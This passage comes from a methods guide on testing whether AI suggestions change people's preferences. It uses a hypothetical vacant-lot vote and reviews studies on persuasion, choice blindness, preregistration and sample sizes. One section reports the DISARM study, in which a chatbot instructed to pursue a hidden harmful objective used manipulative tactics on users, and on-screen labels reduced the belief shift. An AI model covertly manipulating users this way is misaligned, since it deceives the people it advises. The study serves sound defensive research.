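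This calculation doesn't carry over directly, because there is no accuracy figure for whether Tom should want a playground, but part of the argument does. A recommender system that has predicted someone's ratings well gives her evidence about whether she will enjoy a film she hasn't seen. Similarly, a message about the lot can contain facts, such as the number of children living nearby, or remind a resident of something she cares about. Changing an answer for such reasons is not a bias, even though researchers would record it as influence.

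The defence is weaker when a suggestion comes without reasons and people already have the relevant experience. The viewers in the sitcom experiment had just watched the episode, so they could learn little from a number on the screen about whether they had liked it. The trolley experiment is harder to classify. Bare advice shifted people's judgments about as much as advice with reasons, which could mean that they deferred without thinking or that they took the advisor to be competent in ethics. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some participants that a coin toss determined the recommendation. If these participants still follow a bare recommendation, Collins's defence no longer applies, because the recommendation is as irrelevant to the question as the wheel was.

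### Asking again later without the model

If residents vote again after a month with no assistant, the organisers can see how much of the shift has lasted. The evidence so far on whether such shifts last is mixed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, of which 1.9 points (14%) remained at a follow-up. The effect of expert human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In another of the paper's experiments, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating money about four and a half months later.

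*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgments were still present after 14–16 days. Only 47 people completed that follow-up, so it is weak evidence of how much of a shift usually lasts. The two studies also covered different topics, and shifts in moral judgments may fade more slowly than shifts in other attitudes.

Some studies measure a preference only moments after the interaction, when it may be a passing effect of that experience. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiments, where people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. The researchers therefore also ran a study in which people talked to an AI daily for a month.

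A city needs a larger sample to measure lasting effects than immediate ones. If 14% of the 30-point presence effect lasted, about 4 points would remain. With 1,000 residents in each group, the margin of error is also about 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the city would need roughly 2,100 returning residents per group. It would also have to ask the no-suggestion group again, since some people change their answers anyway.

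Whether an answer persists is weak evidence of whether it is the person's own. Tom may return to the garden because he has forgotten about his niece, rather than because he really prefers it. He may stick with the playground because he remembers voting for it. Researchers could test for forgetting by giving half of the returning residents a neutral list of considerations before they vote. If the playground's lead reappears in that half, forgotten reasons would explain some of the decline.

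### Showing reasons for both sides

Residents who have read only the case for the playground can then read the case for the garden and reconsider. If their final answers no longer depend on which case they were assigned first, the original suggestion has stopped influencing them. Researchers need to randomise the order, because the first case can keep some of its influence.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order with 278 people who rated four products on Amazon. Each person saw an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews in random order, and either source could be positive or negative. The researchers wrote the opposing summaries by reversing each judgment in a real one, so both versions covered the same features.

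The study's regression estimates show the AI summary moving attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first and by 0.4 points when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Reviews could therefore displace an impression created by the summary much more than the summary could displace one created by the reviews. A study that always showed the AI's case first and human comments second would make the AI's influence look easy to undo. Distrust of AI might explain the asymmetry, but the sources also differed in length and detail.

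People may not notice that they are missing one side. Participants said they had enough information in about 89% of responses when the two sources agreed, compared with 81% when they conflicted. Residents who say they feel well informed may have heard only one side, from two sources.

An answer that someone gives after reading both cases is an informed preference, and it can differ from H for good reasons. If 60% of the city's no-suggestion group voted for the playground and 68% of residents who had read both cases did, the extra 8 points could be due to what residents learned, but they could also be due to the case for the playground being better written.

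### Revealing the influence

Another test is to tell people how the model tried to influence them and see whether they go back to their earlier answer. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot instructed to pursue a harmful hidden objective. After the chatbot's third reply, some participants began to see labels naming the manipulative tactics in its messages and the hidden incentives behind them. The labels came from the chatbot's own plan, so no separate program had to infer the tactics or incentives.

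On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective without the labels and 3.3 points with them. The labels worked much better than the warnings tested by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which didn't reduce the shift. This may be because the labels were more specific than a general warning and appeared during the conversation, but the two studies also used different tasks.

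The experiment shows that disclosure during a conversation can prevent a shift, but not whether people would reverse a shift that had already happened. Smith and colleagues told everyone about the hidden incentive after the conversation, but they didn't measure the original belief again. They only asked people to re-rate the advice and report whether their opinion of the chatbot and its information had changed.

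The labels may also have led people to dismiss sound reasons along with the manipulative tactics, because calling a message manipulative is itself a suggestion. The study did not include an honest chatbot with the same labels, which would have shown how much people discount good advice. Confidence rose by about 11 points both with and without the labels, so it did not distinguish the groups.

To test whether residents endorse their votes, the city could have 1,000 of them read the playground suggestion and vote, then tell a random half that a coin toss had chosen their message, and let everyone revise. Suppose 90% of the uninformed half still choose the playground, compared with 72% of the informed half. Disclosure would have removed 18 of the 30 points that the suggestion added. The other 12 might reflect endorsement, or reluctance to change a recorded answer.

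### Asking people whether they were influenced

People often don't know what changed their minds, so asking residents would be simpler but unreliable. Wu recalls an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned its position, and they gave other reasons, such as differences in quality that didn't exist.

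The product study found a similar gap. Wang and colleagues compared how far each source moved people's ratings with how helpful people said it was. The AI summary had the larger influence in about 27–28% of cases, but people ranked it above the reviews in only 15.6%. Their rankings matched the more influential source about two-thirds of the time, and when they were wrong, people usually gave too much credit to the reviews. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis. They also asked about helpfulness rather than influence, and a person could reasonably say that a summary changed her rating without helping her.

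People sometimes recognise the influence and change their answers anyway. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which studied AI arguments tailored to each participant, people reported feeling more influenced when the AI used their personal information, but their rankings of the options still changed. The paper concludes that recognising influence is different from resisting it. On the reflective view, not resisting could mean that they accepted the argument, so researchers should also ask participants whether they are glad of the influence.

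The city can check self-reports against its experiment. The group results show that, apart from sampling error, the playground suggestion changed the votes of at least 30% of residents. If only 12% said it had changed their vote, many of those it influenced must have been unaware of the influence or unwilling to admit it. The city can use this comparison to estimate how many such residents there are, but not to identify them.

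### Swapping the recorded choice

Researchers can also show people their earlier answer and ask whether they stand by it. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the instructions for an ideal AI model that they had written in 2023. They rated whether the text still represented their preferences and edited it until it did. This tests endorsement directly, but people might approve of any answer they are told is theirs.

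Psychologists test whether an answer is the person's own by secretly replacing it with one the person rejected and checking whether they notice. They call the failure to notice choice blindness. Wu ran this test with 50 people who were comparing chatbot responses, as people do to help companies train language models. Each participant judged 20 pairs. After four of the choices, a new page showed the rejected response, described it as the participant's selection and asked for a justification. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. The published 95% interval of 86–94% treats the swaps as independent, but they came from 50 people, 39 of whom missed all four, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

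It is tempting to conclude that these people had no preference. The justifications they wrote suggest otherwise:

| What the justification contained | Number of swaps |
| --- | --- |
| An objection that this wasn't the chosen response | 18 (9%) |
| Details from the response they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Details from the swapped response | 42 (21%) |
| Only vague comments that would fit either | 71 (35.5%) |

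Among the undetected swaps with a traceable justification, 69 of 111 matched the original choice. If people had merely invented reasons for the text in front of them, nearly all of these should have matched the swapped response. (Language models did the initial sorting, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.)

Participants who don't object to a swap may still have noticed it. In Wu's study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation afterwards even though they hadn't objected to any of them. Some may have assumed that the website had made a mistake. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured pupil dilation to look for people who notice a swap but don't mention it. Wu reads their results as a sign that people do notice some of the swaps recorded as undetected.

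Memory also matters, because Wu's page showed one response with no label and participants had to recognise an unfamiliar text they had just read alongside a similar one. Someone can prefer one of two short answers about Lucifer and the morning star and forget a moment later which one they preferred.

People can fail to notice that their answers have been changed, even on familiar topics. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered Swedish voters' answers on political issues, and the voters detected at most 22% of the changes. In a similar study in Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so some trace of their original view apparently remained.

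The test is more informative when it compares two groups. The city could swap recorded votes both for residents who had seen a suggestion and for residents who hadn't. Forgetting and politeness would affect both groups alike, so if those who had seen a suggestion objected less often, they might have been less attached to their answers.

Swapping can change the preference it is meant to test. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people can come to like the swapped-in option more within seconds of choosing. Hall and colleagues used altered answers to shift people's voting intentions, although Rieznik and colleagues saw no such shift in Argentina. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people later recalled their answers to a set of statements. Where they had missed a swap, 68% of the recalled answers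 had moved towards the false version, while only 19% of answers to unaltered statements changed at all. A study that includes swaps should therefore run them after every other measurement and never on a vote that counts.

### Checking whether there was a preference to begin with

A better sign that someone lacks a settled preference is that her answers change when nothing relevant has changed. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

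- **Time:** does she give the same answer to the same question on another occasion?
- **Framing:** does her answer survive a change of wording that keeps the meaning?
- **Order:** does it survive a change in the order of presentation?
- **Related items:** do her answers to different questions about the same value fit together?

The results are used to place answers on a scale. At one end are non-attitudes, where a person answers without having a view. Preferences formed on the spot are in the middle, and genuine preferences are at the other end. Measurement errors, such as misreading the task, form a separate category.

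Ghafouri and colleagues applied the checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, the 2023 study that PRISM-X followed up, people scored chatbot responses out of 100. One person saw the same reply to "Hello" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, 4 as measurement errors and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't describe people's ratings in general.

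In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of the requests.

That figure shows that the choice of raters matters, but without an answer key we can't tell whether the new verdicts were better. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half did, so removing the less consistent raters also removes more permissive opinions. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve models trained on such ratings.

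The checks are most useful in the no-suggestion group. If residents there choose the playground regardless of the wording or the week, a suggestion that changes similar residents' choices is displacing a stable preference. Residents whose unaided answers vary with the order of the options may have had little preference to displace. The checks work less well on people who have seen a suggestion, because a model that gives the same advice every time can make their answers consistent. The social security experiment also shows that consistent answers may not be a person's own, since people's prices were consistent with one another despite their arbitrary starting point.

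### Letting people say they have no opinion

The playground vote forced every resident to choose, so it couldn't record that someone had no preference. Suggestions may also make people less willing to admit they have none. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so following its advice was not a sensible way to save effort.

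In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. When the advice simply appeared on the screen in a later experiment, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. Even when people were paid for correct answers and charged for wrong ones, they declined 7% of the time with advice and 39% without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, people who could use the AI reported an average confidence of 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those who couldn't. But across the experiments without payments, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it.

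These were factual questions, and their answers show that people would have done better to decline more often. With a matter of taste, moving from no opinion to an opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. The message may have given a resident her first reason to care about the lot. But if suggestions have the same effect on preferences, a forced choice will hide it. Suppose the city adds a "no opinion" option and gets these results:

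| Suggestion | Playground | Garden | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Playground | 70% | 25% | 5% |

In the full table, support for the garden fell by only 3 points while the "no opinion" group shrank by 25, so the suggestion may mostly have given an answer to people who didn't have one. If the organisers drop everyone without an opinion, the playground's share rises from 60% to 74%, and it looks as though the suggestion won over supporters of the garden. Dropping those people also spoils the random comparison, because the suggestion affects who remains.

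The option to decline should therefore appear in every group, and the study should report all three shares. It also helps not to ask other questions alongside it. Marcoccia and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence after each answer. People without AI declined only 17% of the time, and the researchers suspected that the confidence rating had encouraged guessing. For the vacant lot, the form could offer "I like both equally" and "I don't know enough to choose" as separate answers, because more information is likely to help only the residents who pick the second answer.

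## Combining the comparisons in one study

The comparisons so far address different questions, but one study can make them using the same participants. The city can assign residents at random to four groups, record what the model would have suggested to each of them, and ask everyone to vote again later without the model.

### Four groups and a stored suggestion

Before assigning each resident to a group, the organisers have the assistant generate a suggestion for that resident and store it. Only some residents will see their suggestion. The main outcome is whether a resident's answer matches the stored suggestion.

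| Group | What the resident does | Answers that match the stored suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No suggestion | Answers alone | 58% |
| Real suggestion | Reads the stored suggestion, then answers | 86.5% |
| Opposite suggestion | Reads a message for the other option, then answers | 41.5% |
| Own answer first | Answers, reads the stored suggestion, then keeps or changes the answer | 58% at first |

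The percentages follow from the earlier figures, with the model suggesting the playground to 90% of residents and the garden to 10%. The 58% is the match calculated earlier for residents and a model that answer independently. Showing residents the real suggestion gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 55% = 86.5%, and showing them the opposite one gives 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 10% = 41.5%.

Counting matches with a stored suggestion also works when the assistant adapts to its users, because the no-suggestion group shows how often users' answers match their personalised suggestions even when they don't see them.

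| Comparison | What it estimates | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real suggestion and no suggestion | The presence effect of the assistant in ordinary use | Residents without a suggestion don't ask a chatbot, and similar people drop out of both groups |
| Real suggestion and opposite suggestion | The content effect | Both messages are believable and equally well written |
| Stored suggestions and answers given alone | How much agreement to expect without the suggestion | The hidden suggestions come from the same model, prompt and settings as the visible ones |
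| First answers and answers given alone | Whether people answer differently when they know they can revise | Both groups see the same material |
| Final answers after answering first and answers after the real suggestion | Whether recording an answer makes people harder to move | Both groups have the same time to study the material |
| First and final answers of the same residents | How many moved towards or away from the suggestion | First answers match what people would choose alone, and the organisers can subtract ordinary second thoughts |
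| Later votes after the real suggestion and after none | How much of the effect lasts | Similar people return from both groups |

To measure how often residents change their answers without a suggestion, the organisers can ask a random half of the no-suggestion group to answer again after a neutral page, without recruiting a fifth group. They can still estimate the induced share of agreement only as a range. Testing whether residents endorse their answers requires an extra step, such as telling them how the organisers chose the message they received.

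The stored suggestions also serve as the model-only baseline, as long as the assistant has no information about the residents. If it uses their profiles, the organisers need a separate set of samples generated without the profiles.

### How many residents

The number of people needed in each group depends on how much answers vary and how small a difference the city wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

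Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the playground in the two groups, and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, which statisticians call 80% power. The squared sum is about 7.85. Near 50%, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so detecting a 10-point difference takes

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 390 people per group.

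Answers vary most when opinion is evenly split. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% takes only about 200 per group.

Comparing two effects takes many more people. Suppose the city asks whether the suggestion moves newcomers more than long-time residents. It has to subtract one difference from another, an *interaction* in statistical terms, and the uncertainty of all four groups adds up. *Linear Model and Extensions*, a statistics text from 2024 (*Linear Model and Extensions*), gives the variance as the sum of the four groups' variances, each divided by that group's size. For a 10-point gap between the two effects, this means

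7.85 × (4 × 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 785 people per group,

or 3,140 in total, compared with about 785 in total for a single 10-point effect. This is the fourfold increase that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to plan for. The smallest group matters most. If only 10% of residents were newcomers, the city would need about 8,700 people.

These sample sizes are easy to underestimate. The same guidelines cite evidence that replications in the social sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals. If the city plans for a 10-point effect because an earlier study found one, but the true effect is 5 points, it needs about 1,570 people per group instead of 390. The guidelines also recommend a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI, which raises the required sample from 390 to about 665 per group. They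 allow a looser threshold for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

Testing several effects at once further increases the required sample size. In a simulated example from *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025), a sample of 720 was enough to detect three effects when each test had its own error rate, but 1,056 were needed when the tests shared one error rate.

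### Several answers from each person

The city could ask each resident about 20 different lots instead of one. Answers from the same person resemble each other, so 20 answers from one resident tell the organisers less than one answer from each of 20 residents. The usual correction multiplies the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With 20 answers and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 390 independent answers become about 1,140, which 57 people per group can supply.

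Adding questions has diminishing returns. Asking 100 questions instead of 20 would reduce the number of people needed from 57 to about 43, and no number of questions would reduce it below 39.

This correction applies to studies in which each person stays in one group. If the organisers instead show every resident a suggestion on a random half of the questions, a resident's general fondness for playgrounds affects both halves and largely cancels out. About 36 people in total could then be enough, compared with 114 in two separate groups. The figure of 36 is a minimum because it rests on two doubtful assumptions, that everyone responds equally to suggestions and that earlier suggestions don't affect later answers.

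Answers can also resemble each other because they concern the same lot. We would learn little about lots elsewhere from twenty lots near busy roads, however many residents answered. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for studies in which everyone answers the same questions. The formula applies to numerical answers, such as ratings, and worked well in simulations with 25 questions.

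### A factorial experiment with radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) faced the same trade-off between people and answers. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and mark on a slider how likely each condition was. They separately varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. This is a factorial design, which crosses two factors to show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

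Radiologists' time is expensive, so each of them worked in all four conditions. The researchers used three arrangements:

| Radiologists | What each one read | Repeat readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 159 | 60 patients, with 15 in each condition and the conditions in random order | None |
| 33 | 60 patients, each in all four conditions | Four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 patients, with the clinical history for a random half | Once without the AI, then once with it |

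If radiologists read each patient only once, memory can't affect the result, but the study can't show how one radiologist would read the same patient with and without the AI. Repeating patients after two weeks shows this, if the radiologists have forgotten the earlier predictions. Leaving the AI until last avoids that problem, but the AI's measured effect then includes any effect of a second look. The three arrangements gave similar results, which is stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

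When the radiologists saw neither the AI's predictions nor the history, their probabilities differed from the AI's by 0.212 on average. Showing them the predictions reduced this gap by 0.040. The history barely changed this reduction, with an interaction of 0.002 and a 95% interval from about −0.004 to 0.008.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they ruled out a condition with high confidence and reduced it when they were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve accuracy.

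A preference study has no answer key, so it can't measure accuracy, but it can measure how far each judgment is from the AI's answer. The researchers calculated this distance for every radiologist's reading, including those where they hid the AI's prediction. They also accounted for similarity among readings by the same radiologist and among readings of the same patient. A study of 20 vacant lots should likewise account for similarity among judgments by the same participant and among judgments of the same lot.

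Another useful check is to analyse only the first condition each person encountered. In this experiment, that gave the same reduction of 0.040, but with a standard error of 0.013 instead of 0.003. Having fewer readings would raise the standard error only to about 0.009, so much of the full analysis's precision probably came from comparing radiologists with themselves.

The researchers' test for carry-over is less reassuring for preference studies. Seeing the AI's prediction for a patient in one session didn't bring the radiologist closer to it in the next. But the test compares patients whose predictions the radiologist had seen with those whose predictions the radiologist hadn't. If the radiologists had picked up the AI's general habits, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, their readings of both groups would have shifted together, and the test would not have detected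 it.

There is a hint of such a shift among the 33 radiologists with four sessions, whose unaided readings were 0.015–0.019 closer to the AI's in the later sessions than in the first. But those readings also moved closer to the specialists' standard, so the radiologists may have just got better at the task. All 227 radiologists had also seen the AI's output for 50 example patients during training, so even their first unaided readings came after contact with the AI.

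### What to drop when the budget is small

The later vote is the easiest to drop, because a small study is unlikely to detect the part of the effect that lasts. The group that answers first can be dropped next, unless the city is interested in the order. The remaining three groups need about 390 residents each, or roughly 1,180 in total, to detect 10-point differences.

If there is money for only two groups, a city deciding whether to offer the assistant should compare the real suggestion with no suggestion. A researcher who wants to know whether people follow the model's recommendation should compare the real suggestion with the opposite one, although this won't show how far each message moved people from their unaided answers. Splitting 400 people among four groups is a poor compromise, because groups of 100 can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Even the smallest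 study should store the hidden suggestions, because doing so costs very little.

A factorial design can also save money. If the city wants to test both the suggestion and a sheet of facts about the neighbourhood, it can cross them so that every resident counts towards both comparisons. One study of about 785 people can then replace two studies of 785 each.

The saving depends on what the city wants to know. If the suggestion adds 30 points for residents without the fact sheet and 10 for residents with it, the average of 20 is correct for a city that gives the sheet to half of its residents. Using that average would be an error in a city that gives the sheet to nobody, where the suggestion adds 30 points. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) argues that such errors come from using a comparison that doesn't match the question,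 not from the factorial design itself.

### What to fix before collecting data

Asking a model the same question in many ways costs very little, so researchers can easily keep trying until a result looks right. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring in language models, varying choices such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

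Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data. Her template is for experiments on AI agents, so it fits the model-only baseline best, but most of it applies to joint judgments too. The city's plan should state:

- the main comparison, the outcome and the statistical test, with every other analysis marked as exploratory
- the number of residents to recruit and when to stop
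- the exclusion rules, using only what happens before a resident sees a suggestion
- the dated version of the model, its settings and the date of access
- the full text of the prompts, hidden instructions and prepared messages
- what happens when the model refuses to answer or a resident leaves early
- how many prompts and models the organisers tried beforehand, and what they found

The last item is easy to leave out. After testing fifteen prompts, the organisers may have picked the one that happened to give the expected result, though Vaccaro points out that testing that many isn't misconduct. In the vote, they might have chosen the playground message because it moved the most people in a pilot, in which case the 30 points would reflect an unusually persuasive message.

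Researchers can change their plans if they report the change. Agarwal and colleagues preregistered their experiment and state that their method for choosing between models of belief updating was not part of the plan.

### What an outsider needs to check the claim

Medicine has long-standing checklists for reporting trials, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists several newer versions for AI, including CONSORT-AI for clinical trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) found no such standards for studies of how AI changes what people can do, and advised researchers to borrow from medicine and the social sciences. The 2026 trial guidelines are meant to fill this gap, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

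The report of a preference study should at least give the number of residents who were assigned to each group, and how many of them answered, were excluded and returned. It should also give the number who chose each option, split by the stored suggestion. Readers can recalculate the 30-point effect and its interval from "600 of 1,000 without a suggestion and 900 of 1,000 with one", but not from "90% agreement" alone.

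The report should also include the messages, prompts and model version, because a provider may replace the model within weeks. If the organisers share anonymised answers and analysis code, others can test whether the result depends on a particular choice. The trial guidelines cite a large project in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion but only 34% came close to the original estimate.

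The guidelines also include a template for stating the result in one sentence. For the vote, it might read: "Among residents choosing a use for one vacant lot, showing a message for the playground raised its share by 30 percentage points (95% interval 26 to 34), compared with showing no message, when residents answered immediately." It specifies the people, the comparison, the outcome and the timing. If researchers can't fill in one of these, they are probably claiming more than their design supports.

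### Three claims with a missing comparison

A 90% acceptance rate doesn't show that a model matches its users' values. The rate needs to be compared with the choices of people who didn't see the suggestions, and in the vote, 60% of residents would have chosen the playground anyway. Acceptance is also a poor test of a match because 55% of residents accepted the garden suggestion. By that test, a model that always recommended the garden would match the values of most residents too.

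The assistant may have influenced residents even if the vote was 60% both with and without it. To find out, the organisers need to compare the groups with and without the assistant separately for each stored suggestion. Suppose the assistant recommends the playground to a third of residents and the garden to the rest. If support for the playground rises by 30 points among the first third and falls by 15 among the other two-thirds, the overall vote stays at 60%, but the assistant has changed the votes of at least one resident in five.

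**"The suggestion changed newcomers' votes but not long-time residents' votes, so knowing the area protects people."** Suppose each of the four groups has 400 people and opinion is close to evenly split. The suggestion adds 10 points among newcomers (p = 0.005) and 5 points among long-time residents (p = 0.16). Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the claim is about the difference between the effects, which is 5 points with a 95% interval from about −5 to 15. The data therefore don't show that the groups responded differently. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that knowing the area was the reason, because length of residence wasn't randomly assigned. Long-time residents may also be older, or less used to taking advice from a chatbot. To test the explanation, the city could give a random half of the newcomers the fact sheet about the neighbourhood and check whether the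 suggestion changes their votes less than it changes the other newcomers' votes.
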